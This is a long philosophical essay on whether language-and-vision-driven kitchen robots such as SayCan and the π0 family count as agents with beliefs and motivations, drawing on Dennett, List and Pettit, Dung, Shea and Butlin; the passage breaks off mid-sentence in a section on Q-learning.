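# Whether embodied AI systems are agents, and what would count as their motivations and representations

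## Robots that act on words and pictures, and the question of agency

An embodied AI system senses and acts on the physical world through a robot body. Older factory robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. In the newer kind, a neural network computes the movements from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. For example, a kitchen robot might have two arms on a wheeled base and a camera on each wrist. Someone tells it to move a bowl to the sink. It rolls to the counter, grips the bowl by the rim, carries it to the sink and lets go. A bystander might well say that the robot wanted the bowl in the sink and believed the bowl was on the counter. Whether anything inside the robot counts as a want or a belief depends partly on what wants and beliefs are, which is a philosophical question, and partly on how the robot gets from instruction to motion, which is an engineering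 question.

Robots of this kind already do paid work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, and a two-armed robot that removes rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. Both machines come from other firms but run on Physical Intelligence's neural networks. An earlier network in the same family has controlled robots that put dishes in sinks.

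### A language model choosing among ready-made skills

One early design used a language-model planner, a language model that breaks an instruction into steps for separate robot skills to carry out. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built a planner of this kind, SayCan, for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen at Google. The robot had 551 skills, each a short routine with a label in words, such as "pick up the can".

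A language model alone is a poor planner for a particular robot because it has no access to the room. If someone asks for help with a spill, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. SayCan therefore scores each of the robot's skills by multiplying two probabilities. The language model estimates the probability that the skill's label is a sensible next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A second network, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, the software adds that skill's label to the text, and the scoring repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

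In the bowl example, using invented numbers, the language model gives "pick up the bowl" 0.6 and "find a bowl" 0.3. With the bowl in view, the value function gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the bowl. If no bowl is in view, the value for picking up falls to 0.1 and its product to 0.06. That is below the 0.27 for finding a bowl, so the robot looks for one first.

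SayCan's language model learned by predicting text, while the robot learned its best movement skills by imitating human demonstrations. The value functions were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, as judged by human raters from video. With that reward, a value function's output amounts to a forecast of whether a skill will work, although the name suggests a liking for something. On 101 instructions, raters accepted the robot's plan 84% of the time in a mock kitchen and judged the task done 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of the errors to the value functions and the other 65% to the language model, which often chose "done" too early on long tasks. But on instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, the value functions raised planning success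 from 18% to 64%.

So SayCan contains a fairly good candidate for something belief-like, but a candidate for wanting is harder to find. Although the instruction is in the language model's text and shapes every choice, no part of the system compares the kitchen with the instruction to see whether the bowl is in the sink. If the bowl slips out of the gripper, the text still lists "pick up the bowl" among the steps taken. The only correction comes from the value functions when the system chooses its next step, a limitation Ahn and colleagues acknowledge.

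### One network from picture to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, without choosing from a menu of skills. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) added a second component, the action expert, which generates movements from what the vision-language backbone has encoded. The action expert is a smaller set of network weights, 300 million compared with the backbone's 3 billion. Their *π0.5* follows the same plan and would handle the bowl roughly as follows.

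When someone types "put the dishes in the sink", the backbone takes in that prompt, the images from four cameras and the current joint positions, and produces a short subtask such as "pick up the bowl". The same network then runs again with the images and the subtask, and the action expert produces a chunk of movements. In π0 a chunk held 50 actions, or one second of motion at the top rate of 50 actions a second. Simple controllers move the joints towards those targets, with no separate path planner or collision check. Then the cycle repeats. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tried this in three real homes that were absent from the training data, and the robots managed jobs such as clearing dishes into the sink, typically in two to five minutes.

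The movements in π0.5 depend on the subtask and the images, and only indirectly on the original prompt. This matters for the question of whether the system wants anything, because "put the dishes in the sink" affects the arm only through a few words like "pick up the bowl". The action expert is even more limited. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that it has access to the scene and the words only through the backbone's internal activity.

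The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a chunk of actions from a human demonstration, $x_1$, and a chunk of pure random noise, $x_0$. It mixes the two in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network has to predict the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

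Here $o$ stands for what the backbone has encoded from the images and words, $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small on average. For example, if the demonstrator's target angle for one wrist joint was 0.6 and the noise was −0.4, then at $t=0.5$ the network receives 0.1 and should output 1.0. When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to draw on, so the network starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps, each adding a tenth of the difference it predicts, and ends up at a movement like those in the recordings. If some demonstrators grasped the bowl by its left rim and others by its right, a network that learned their average would reach for the middle. Starting from random noise lets the motion settle on one side or the other.

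The formula rewards matching what the human demonstrators did, and has no term for bowls, sinks or whether the task succeeded. If the demonstrators had dropped one bowl in ten, a perfect learner would drop about one in ten as well. The subtask phrases are also learned by imitation. People labelled the recordings step by step, and expert users talked the robot through tasks to supply examples of good subtasks. Success affects training indirectly, because Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes that were not overly long for the robot data in π0.5's final training stage.

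Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the newer model, *π0.7*, on failures as well, and on runs that earlier models had carried out without a human at the controls. Annotators scored each episode from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and these labels became part of the prompt. The training objective is still to make the recorded actions likely, given the prompt. The network learns what both clumsy and good attempts look like, and whoever runs the robot prompts for a good one. On this evidence, the preference for success over failure belongs to the person writing the prompt. The robot may still have goals, since a network that imitates people pursuing goals might come to organise its own behaviour around outcomes. But it might just acquire their habits, and we cannot tell which from the training objective.

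### Shopping lists and directions of fit

To look for wants inside such a network, we need a description of wanting that does not presuppose a human being. Philosophers often start from an example in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what happens when a list and the basket disagree. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

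The same contrast applies to internal states. A representational state, like the detective's list, depicts how things are and can be wrong about it. A motivational state, like the shopper's list, sets how things are to be and moves the system to bring that about. The philosopher Michael Smith turned this metaphor into something closer to a test. Roughly, he holds that a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, while a desire survives and disposes its owner to change the world.

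To run a version of that test on the kitchen robot, somebody could slide the bowl to the far end of the counter while the gripper is reaching for it. A state that represents the bowl's position should change with the next camera image, while a state that sets the goal of getting the bowl into the sink should stay the same and cause the arm to take a new route.

The parts of π0.5 fit this distinction rather unevenly. The encoding of the camera image has roughly the detective's role, although the network replaces it entirely on each run rather than revising it in response to new evidence. The prompt has somewhat the shopper's role because it stays the same while the scene changes, but only because the software feeds it in again on every cycle. The subtask phrase falls between the two. "Pick up the bowl" steers the arm, but the network should drop the phrase as soon as the picture shows the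 bowl in the gripper, much as a person stops trying to pick up something they are already holding.

The clearest candidate for a motivational state came with π0.7, a model that can take subgoal images as well as words. These images show how the scene should look a few moments later, and a separate image-generating network makes them while the robot works. One might show the bowl resting in the sink while the real bowl is still on the counter. The image is then false as a description of the kitchen but not faulty as a specification of what to do next, and the robot's movements depend on it. Ai and colleagues trained the image generator to produce the frame that actually came at the end of each recorded step, so the image is a prediction by training, even though the robot uses it as a target. The direction of fit therefore depends on what the rest of the system does with a state, and can't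 be determined from the state's format or origin.

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that direction of fit does not explain either attitude. They describe cases in which a belief survives a contrary perception or a desire does not, the opposite of what Smith's test predicts. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle ahead but keeps believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts to lose. The underlying problem is what "perception" means in Smith's test. If it means mere appearance, beliefs often survive it, as with the puddle. If it means an appearance that the subject accepts as accurate, it already involves a belief, and the definition is circular.

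This objection is serious for anyone who wants to define belief and desire from scratch, but less serious for someone who only wants to sort a robot's internal states. An experimenter who slides the bowl along the counter knows that it has moved without having to ask whether the robot accepts the evidence. The experimenter can then look for states that change when the bowl moves and states that persist and guide the robot's actions. States found this way may lack much of what people mean by belief and desire.

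### Questions that come apart

That gap is one reason to keep several questions about the robot separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard theory in philosophy adds that for something to count as an action, desires, beliefs and intentions must cause it in the right way. Critics find this too demanding for simple organisms, which seem to act without representing anything. A common reply is that the standard theory describes one important kind of agency among others. Christian List and Philip Pettit's influential account requires an agent to have representational states, motivational states and the capacity to act on them.

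*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) characterizes agency by a profile of seven capacities rather than a definition. A system may have each capacity to a different degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On this view, even a smart robot vacuum has some claim to being an agent, as long as one recognizes how limited its profile is. The kitchen robots have uneven profiles. SayCan scores its options by their chance of success, which is close to what Chai and Railton mean by expectation. π0.5 has a rudimentary kind of planning in its subtasks but computes no expected value for its possible actions. The robots are weakest at learning, which Chai and Railton define as noticing when an outcome departs from expectation and revising accordingly. In the working routine that Physical Intelligence describes, the developers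 do this by studying the robot's failures, deciding what new demonstrations to collect and retraining the model. People also supply the goals, as Chai and Railton say of most current AI systems.

Whether the robot wants anything is a further question, because wanting usually involves more than steering towards an outcome. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, but she also likes the thought of it and keeps thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out rival theories about which of these effects is essential. The most widely held is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A robot could in principle meet that condition if it has anything that counts as a belief and changes its means when the usual ones fail. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, which would rule the robot out unless it can feel.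 Others tie it to reward-based learning, which a network trained purely by imitation lacks. A robot might therefore have a goal, in the sense of an outcome its behaviour is directed at, without having a desire.

Moral agency is a still stronger notion, since a moral agent can be held to moral standards. A vacuum cleaner may have some claim to being an agent, but nobody blames it for breaking a vase. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in that they care about their own motives and want to have some and not others. Chai and Railton include regulating oneself by norms among the capacities of more sophisticated agents, beyond their seven basic ones. A robot can turn a prompt into a movement of its gripper without either capacity.

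Consciousness is mostly separate from all of these questions. One can ask what steers a robot's arm without knowing whether the robot is conscious. But Galen Strawson holds that a creature without consciousness can't have desires or beliefs, so on his view one must know whether a robot is conscious before one can say whether it wants anything.

We can work out by argument what a state would have to do to count as a motivation or a representation, but we need evidence to tell whether a given network has one. To get it, researchers change the instruction or the scene and watch what the robot does. Wulff and Cangelosi are among those who have tested how much the words matter at all, which is still an open question. Behaviour is limited as evidence, because a robot that tracks the bowl looks exactly like one that repeats a motion to the place where bowls stood in training until somebody moves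 the bowl. Other researchers therefore intervene inside the network. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied internal activity from one task into a robot facing another. Researchers can also observe robots on long jobs in homes and workplaces to see whether they keep to a goal when things go wrong. Studies of how people see robots can explain why the bystander in the kitchen said "wanted", but they can't show whether the bystander was right.

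## Describing a robot by its goals and beliefs

The bystander explains the robot's trip to the sink by what it wanted and believed, just as people explain each other's actions. The standard theory of action uses the same kind of explanation to define an action as behavior that states such as beliefs and desires cause in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson, following Aristotle, compared such states to the premises of an argument. One premise gives a goal (the bowl should be in the sink) and the other gives a means (carrying the bowl to the sink would get it there).

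The words "in the right way" rule out flukes. Suppose the subtask "pick up the bowl" makes the gripper close too hard, and the bowl shoots out and lands in the sink. The subtask caused the bowl to end up where it should be, but the robot hardly put it there on purpose. Such cases have been the theory's most serious problem, because it is hard to say in general what the right way is.

A more basic problem for robots is what it takes to have a belief or a desire at all. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. The kitchen robots can follow short spoken or written commands, but that is probably not the linguistic competence he had in mind. Most supporters of the standard theory are realists about mental states, and would credit a robot with a belief only if it had an internal state with the right content. Instrumentalists require only that describing the system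 in terms of beliefs and desires helps to predict what it does.

### Predicting the robot as if it were rational

The best-known account of the second kind is the intentional stance of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways to predict what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, she assumes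 that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. If she attributes a false belief to it, she has to explain how the belief arose. For example, the robot might reach towards the oven door because the glass reflects the bowl and it believes the bowl is there.

Predicting the kitchen robot's behaviour from the physical stance would mean tracking motor currents, friction and billions of network weights. The design stance is less useful than it is with a clock, because the robot's behaviour came from training that engineers designed, and they didn't design the behaviour directly. Knowing that the network learned from demonstrations isn't enough to predict whether the arm will reach around a cereal box in front of the bowl. From the intentional stance, we can quickly predict that it will, because the robot wants the bowl and can see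 the box. If many such predictions come true, then on Dennett's account the robot really is a believer, and there is no further question of whether it merely behaves like one.

This criterion looks far too easy to satisfy. Dennett himself points out that one could treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit. For a system to qualify, the intentional stance has to yield predictions that we could not have made without it.

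The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a worry that follows from this reply. Imagine Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from particles alone. The intentional stance would add nothing to their predictions, so from their point of view people would seem not to be believers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for shares, yet not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, the kitchen robot may grip the bowl at either edge and pass a chair on either side, and the bowl still ends up in the sink. Someone who computed one path joint by joint, without noticing that the others lead to the same result, would not have understood what the robot was doing. Dennett argues that observers are free to take the intentional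 stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. That fact is separate from how readily people take the stance towards robots.

Dennett also accepts that the pattern sometimes breaks down. When a person deceives herself, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes. Similar cases are probably common in robots. If a robot arm closes its gripper on empty air, moves to the sink and opens the gripper there, one could say that it believes it is holding the bowl, or that it has no beliefs about the bowl. On Dennett's view, perhaps neither description is the correct one.

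### Three conditions and a tabletop robot

List and Pettit set out their conditions for agency in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether companies and other organised groups can be agents, so the conditions could not presuppose a brain. The system needs representational states, motivational states, and the capacity to process both so that it intervenes suitably whenever its environment fails to match what the motivational states specify. Carrying a bowl to the sink once doesn't meet the third condition, because the robot also has to act when the bowl slips out of its grip halfway.

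Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot that sets objects upright on a table. It keeps scanning the surface, and when it finds a bottle on its side, it rolls over, grasps the bottle and lifts it. A sunflower also has something like a purpose, since it keeps turning to face the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent. The robot differs because it has to adjust its behaviour to the size, shape, distance and direction of each object, which it can do only if it registers those details and acts on them. It can also fail in belief, as when poor lighting misleads it about where a bottle is, or in action, as when it sees a glass correctly but knocks it off the table.

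Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies the conditions for agency to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language model, whose task might be to "move the bowl to the sink". She counts the model's weights, its internal activity and the current camera image as representational states, the task as the motivational state, and the arm's ability to pick up the bowl as the capacity to intervene. On this reading, the arm is an agent even if its motivation includes no human values.

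Dai applies the account rather quickly. A network's weights hold what it has learned about kitchens, but they also hold its tendencies to move in certain ways, so they can't simply be counted as representations. And an arm that can lift a bowl won't necessarily do so whenever the bowl is out of place. But Dai's aim is to show how little we can learn about ethics from this kind of agency, which she calls mechanistic. List and Pettit themselves set further conditions for holding an agent responsible. It must face a choice between something good and something bad, be able to judge which is which, and have the control needed to choose. Dai finds it unclear whether the arm meets either of the first two conditions.

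### From agency to free will

List (2025) extends the approach to free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. The first is roughly the agency already described, in which a system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

Alternative possibilities are different courses of action that the system could take. List argues that we already assume them when we explain an action by a goal. If we say that the robot put the bowl in the sink because it was clearing up, we assume that it could have done something else, such as leave the bowl on the counter. One objection is that a computer is deterministic. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one movement can follow, and even the "random" noise that starts off the action expert usually comes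 from a fixed calculation. List replies that possibility depends on the level of description. Many exact states fit the description "has an instruction to clear up and sees a bowl on the counter", and they may lead to different actions, so several futures are open at the level where we talk about goals. List counts these alternatives only where the system is best explained as choosing among them, which rules out a roulette wheel even though it also has several possible outcomes when described loosely.

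Causal control means that a system's goals and representations make the difference to what it does. For List, a goal or representation controls an action if the system would not have performed the action without it, and would have performed the action again with it in similar circumstances. In π0.5, the subtask phrase "pick up the bowl" might pass this test. It would pass if the arm went elsewhere when the phrase was changed to "pick up the cup", and still went for the bowl when the phrase stayed the same but the light or the starting noise was slightly different. The phrase would then explain the movement better than a list of the network's activations, which differ on every run.

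List adopts Dennett's method but not his definition of an intentional system. Dennett writes that anything usefully predictable from the intentional stance is an intentional system "by definition", and List thinks many people will object that this makes agency depend on the observer. He instead treats a good intentional explanation as evidence of agency. Physicists explain the motion of bodies well by assuming gravity, and that success is a reason to think gravity exists, but nobody defines gravity as the success of the explanation. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one is not the same as being able to drive.

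List treats predictability as an indicator of agency, and indicators can mislead, so a robot could be highly predictable as an agent without being one. Evidence from inside the network is therefore relevant in a way it isn't on a purely behavioural account. List also argues that a network trained only to reduce an error score might develop states that function as beliefs, even though the score has no term for truth. Citing the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he says these states could arise as a by-product, since an accurate map of the world helps with many problems. The same could hold for a robot that learns to copy people. People reach around cereal boxes, for example, and their movements are easier to predict if the robot represents where the box is.

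### The thermostat

A thermostat has a state that varies with the room temperature and a setpoint for what that temperature should be, and it switches the boiler on or off when the two differ. It meets List and Pettit's three conditions if they are taken literally, and probably does so more reliably than any kitchen robot. Dennett is willing to say that the thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Most people are unwilling to say this, and they conclude that something is wrong with the account.

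Some researchers accept that even simple devices can be described as agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical theory of treating a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether "true" agency requires more. The theory deliberately includes thermostats, and a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in more than one reasonable way. That is a sensible starting point for the mathematics, but it is little help in deciding whether a kitchen robot is an agent in a sense that an oven is not.

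A better response is to compare the intentional description with its rivals. *Agents and Devices* (2018) does this for three of Dennett's examples. If we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we also have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its motion more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett's third example is a game-playing computer, which the paper illustrates with AlphaGo, a later program that plays the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks plays at a high level by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description. The intentional stance can therefore be useful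 even for a purely reactive system.

List proposes a similar test. He would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explained its behavior clearly better than not doing so, which rules out thermostats and simple chess computers. He adds that an AI system might qualify if it is too complex for other explanations to be practical. Relying on complexity is risky with robots, because a list of weights is seldom the strongest alternative to an explanation like "it wants the bowl in the sink". A VLA's weights are as hard to read as AlphaGo's, but a stronger alternative is "it repeats the reach that people made in kitchens like this one", which is nearly as short and mentions no goal.

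In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the British philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so there is no need to mention wanting food. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements share only a tendency to get it food, and they occur in situations that share only the fact that it could do something to get food, or that they closely resemble situations where it could. The idea of getting food is then indispensable. Bennett includes the resemblance so that the animal can make mistakes, as a robot might if it reached for a bowl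 printed on a tea towel.

The thermostat fails Bennett's condition because it has only one kind of input and one kind of output. A kitchen robot would meet the condition if it carried bowls, slid plates too wide to grip and moved a chair that blocked the way, and if these movements had nothing in common except that they got dishes to the sink. It would fail if a list of demonstrated motions covered everything it did.

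Others would decide whether a system is an agent by its internal processes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence, partly because outside constraints can stop a system from doing what it is capable of, as when a brain forms an intention that the body can't carry out. On this view the thermostat is not an agent because it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it only compares a reading with a setpoint and does not evaluate what the difference means in the situation. π0.5 might also fail a test like this, since it computes no values for alternative actions. SayCan would come closer to passing because it scores every skill.

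Dennett thinks thermostats and people differ only in degree. A basic thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. But suppose it could also see shivering occupants, hear their complaints, draw on some knowledge of geography and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. The more such connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without reorganisation, and the more definitely its states are about heat and the particular room it is in. By that measure a VLA is far from a thermostat, because nobody could rewire it to regulate a water tank.

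### Profiles in place of a yes or no

If agency comes in degrees, it may also have several dimensions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes five, most of which have a minimal and a higher level. He assumes that machines can be agents, which philosophers who tie agency to a living body would dispute.

The basic dimension is goal-directedness. At the minimal level, a system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. The higher level requires goal-directed control, in which the system represents how valuable outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, without representing their outcomes. Psychologists can distinguish the two kinds of control in animals by making a food less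 attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it.

Autonomy, the second dimension, begins with acting without a prompt. Its higher level also requires behaviour and goals that come more from learning than from the designer. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. Dung takes this requirement from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. The most demanding dimension is intentionality, or acting for reasons. A system meets it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. Dung holds that nothing scores on the other four dimensions without minimal goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random would not be an agent, even if it needed no help from anyone.

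Chai and Railton's seven capacities overlap with these dimensions, but they count representation, expectation and decision-making separately. They put a nerve cell and a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom, since each only triggers a fixed response. A sponge larva ranks a little higher. It has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see the capacities as working together, so that acting on an expectation also tests it. On their view, a robot that never notices when a grasp has failed also can't learn from what it does.

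Neither account ranks all systems on one scale. For Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This largely but not completely answers the thermostat objection. A thermostat keeps restoring one state after disturbances, so it may well count as minimally goal-directed, depending on how many "kinds of situation" a changing temperature provides. But it scores almost nothing on the other dimensions, so calling it an agent implies little about it.

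### Goals that pull against each other

A machine could score well on most of these capacities and still achieve nothing because it keeps undoing its own work. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts of agency based on real internal representations have overlooked this possibility.

On behaviour-based accounts, an observer can ascribe goals to a system only if its behaviour is coherent. If a robot carried a bowl to the sink and back to the table all day, an observer would have no good grounds for saying that it wanted the bowl in either place. So any system that counts as an agent on such an account already has some coherence. A realist account doesn't guarantee this. One internal state might represent the bowl in the sink as a goal while another represents the bowl on the table as a goal, and the robot might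 correctly calculate how to bring about whichever is active. Each state can be a genuine representation regardless of the other. A realist who thinks that agents act with some unity of purpose therefore has to add that as a separate requirement.

Shea illustrates the point with a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. He avoids gorging himself because he weighs the two goals against each other fairly stably. If the weights changed from moment to moment, he would achieve neither goal, however cleverly he pursued each. The danger of such instability grows as the ways a system chooses and controls its behaviour become more complex, so Shea proposes that the mechanisms for keeping goals consistent are a separate dimension of agency.

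One could object that coherence makes agents more effective but isn't what makes them agents. People dither, break resolutions and work against themselves, yet they are still agents. Shea grants that substantial incoherence is normal in people, and he deliberately defines coherence loosely. His claim is easier to accept as one about degree than as a threshold that a system must pass. On the degree reading, a system that constantly undermines itself is less of an agent than one that doesn't.

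### Four machines compared

These accounts are easier to compare if we apply them to the same four machines: a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner, an arm driven by a VLA such as π0.5, and a robot that combines a VLA with a planner and a memory that lasts from one task to the next. The fourth resembles a household robot that Chai and Railton describe as a very hard challenge. Their robot would learn what people in the house eat, check the fridge, order what is missing and put the groceries away.

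| | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | VLA-driven arm | Robot with planner and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a description by goals beat its rivals? | No, they are equally simple | Somewhat | Only if it copes when the usual motion fails | Probably, if it switches means to reach the same end |
| Does it start by itself? | Yes | Yes | No, it waits for an instruction | Yes, if it has a standing task |
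| Does it plan? | No | Hardly | In short subtasks | Yes |
| What keeps its goals consistent? | It has only one | A fixed priority | The person giving instructions | It needs a mechanism of its own |

The robot vacuum cleaner fits a description in terms of goals and beliefs surprisingly well. In Chai and Railton's example, it learns a map of the room by wandering around, checks the floor for dust from time to time and switches itself on when there is enough. Many models also return to a charger when the battery runs low, so they have two aims that can conflict and a simple rule for choosing between them. The vacuum cleaner can do very few things, but it acts more on its own initiative than the arm does.

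The arm can do far more kinds of things, and it learned nearly all of them, as Dung requires for the higher level of autonomy. Yet it seems to miss the lower level, because it does nothing until somebody types an instruction. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes from cases like this that the agency of such machines belongs to a collaboration in which people initiate and supervise. List replies that an agent may be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still be an agent while it works. List seems right that waiting for a prompt doesn't rule out agency afterwards. But Nyholm's point fits π0.5 in one respect, because it works on one instruction at a time and the person who types the instructions keeps them from conflicting. Whether the arm has even minimal goal-directedness of its own depends on whether it steers towards outcomes or replays motions, and the accounts can't settle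 that without experiments.

The fourth robot, with its planner and lasting memory, would have the best claim to being an agent on nearly every account. It could keep a task going for days, and an observer could predict its behavior by asking what it was trying to do. Shea's requirement is also demanding only for this robot. Suppose it has standing instructions to keep the counter clear and to have the table laid for meals. It puts the bowl in the sink, notices that the table is missing a bowl, fetches the one from the sink, and then finds a dirty bowl on the table. Each trip might succeed, and each plan might be sensible given the goal active at the time, but the robot will keep carrying the same bowl back and forth unless something in it weighs the two instructions against each other.

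## When an internal state counts as a motivation

An internal state counts as a motivation only if it moves the system. The robot that keeps carrying one bowl between the table and the sink has two stored instructions that meet this condition, since each moves it in turn. Many of the things people call an AI system's goals do not. Engineers may use the word "goal" for the objective they trained a network on, the reward they gave it in training, or an instruction somebody typed earlier, and some of these no longer exist by the time the arm moves. So for each candidate we need to know whether it helps produce the movement or only helped produce the network.

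### What moves the robot and what only shaped it

The training objective is the easiest candidate to rule out. Computers calculated π0.5's prediction error during training but don't calculate it while the robot works, so deleting the formula now wouldn't stop the arm from reaching for the bowl. Training also need not have made the network aim at a low error. A contributor to the forum thread *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that to pursue a training target, a system may have to behave as if it wants something, but it need not want that target in particular.

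The case against counting reward as a motivation is less obvious, because the word suggests something the system is after. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, describes this number as the researcher's way of communicating what the system should achieve. The timing also counts against reward as a motivation. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that a simple network first computes its output, and only then does the software use the reward to adjust the weights. The reward for one reach towards the bowl therefore can't affect how the network computed that reach. One exception is a method called algorithm distillation, in which the network receives past rewards along with past observations and actions, so those rewards can change what it does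 next. In the ordinary case, the reward acts on the system from outside. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares one kind of reinforcement learner to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates those desires, and it treats the reward function as part of the demon.

The value estimates a system learns from reward can be better candidates for motivations than reward itself. Many of these systems learn to estimate an action's expected value, the total reward that will probably follow from it. In Haas's example of making coffee, only drinking the coffee is rewarding in itself, but grinding the beans has a high expected value because there is no coffee without it. If a system computes these estimates while it operates and picks the action with the highest one, they do move it to act. Butlin compares the action values in DQN, a network that learned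 to play Atari games, to feelings of motivation. SayCan's value functions also produce estimates while the robot operates, but these predict whether an action will succeed, so they affect what the robot does without setting its goal.

The current instruction sets what the robot is to achieve, and it is present while the arm moves. A stored list of goals is similar but lasts longer. Neither does anything alone, just as a note on the fridge that says "clear the counter" has no effect on someone who can't read it or doesn't care. In π0.5, the instruction leads to movements only because the weights dispose the network to respond to such words and images with those movements.

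Those dispositions are the last candidate, and everything the robot does depends on them. But a disposition to swing the arm left whenever a bowl is in view isn't enough for a motivation, or every reflex would count as one. The most plausible motivation in a robot is therefore a combination of an instruction that specifies an outcome and weights that dispose the robot to bring it about. Whether this combination qualifies depends on what sort of disposition the weights contain, and one way to find out is to look at how they acquired it.

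### Learning what an action makes possible

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that learning is what turns behaviour into action. For example, a bird might eat a red pellet, find it tasty and learn to go for red pellets. Learning connects a state of the bird's visual system to pecking because that state goes along with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there is a red pellet in front of it, and that this thought governs its pecking.

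Butlin objects that the theory also counts image classifiers as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and training connected them to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, the condition that Dung borrows for planning. Information about how the system's outputs change its next inputs has to influence the learning, and the learning has to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, shows how this can work. After each action, the software computes an error:

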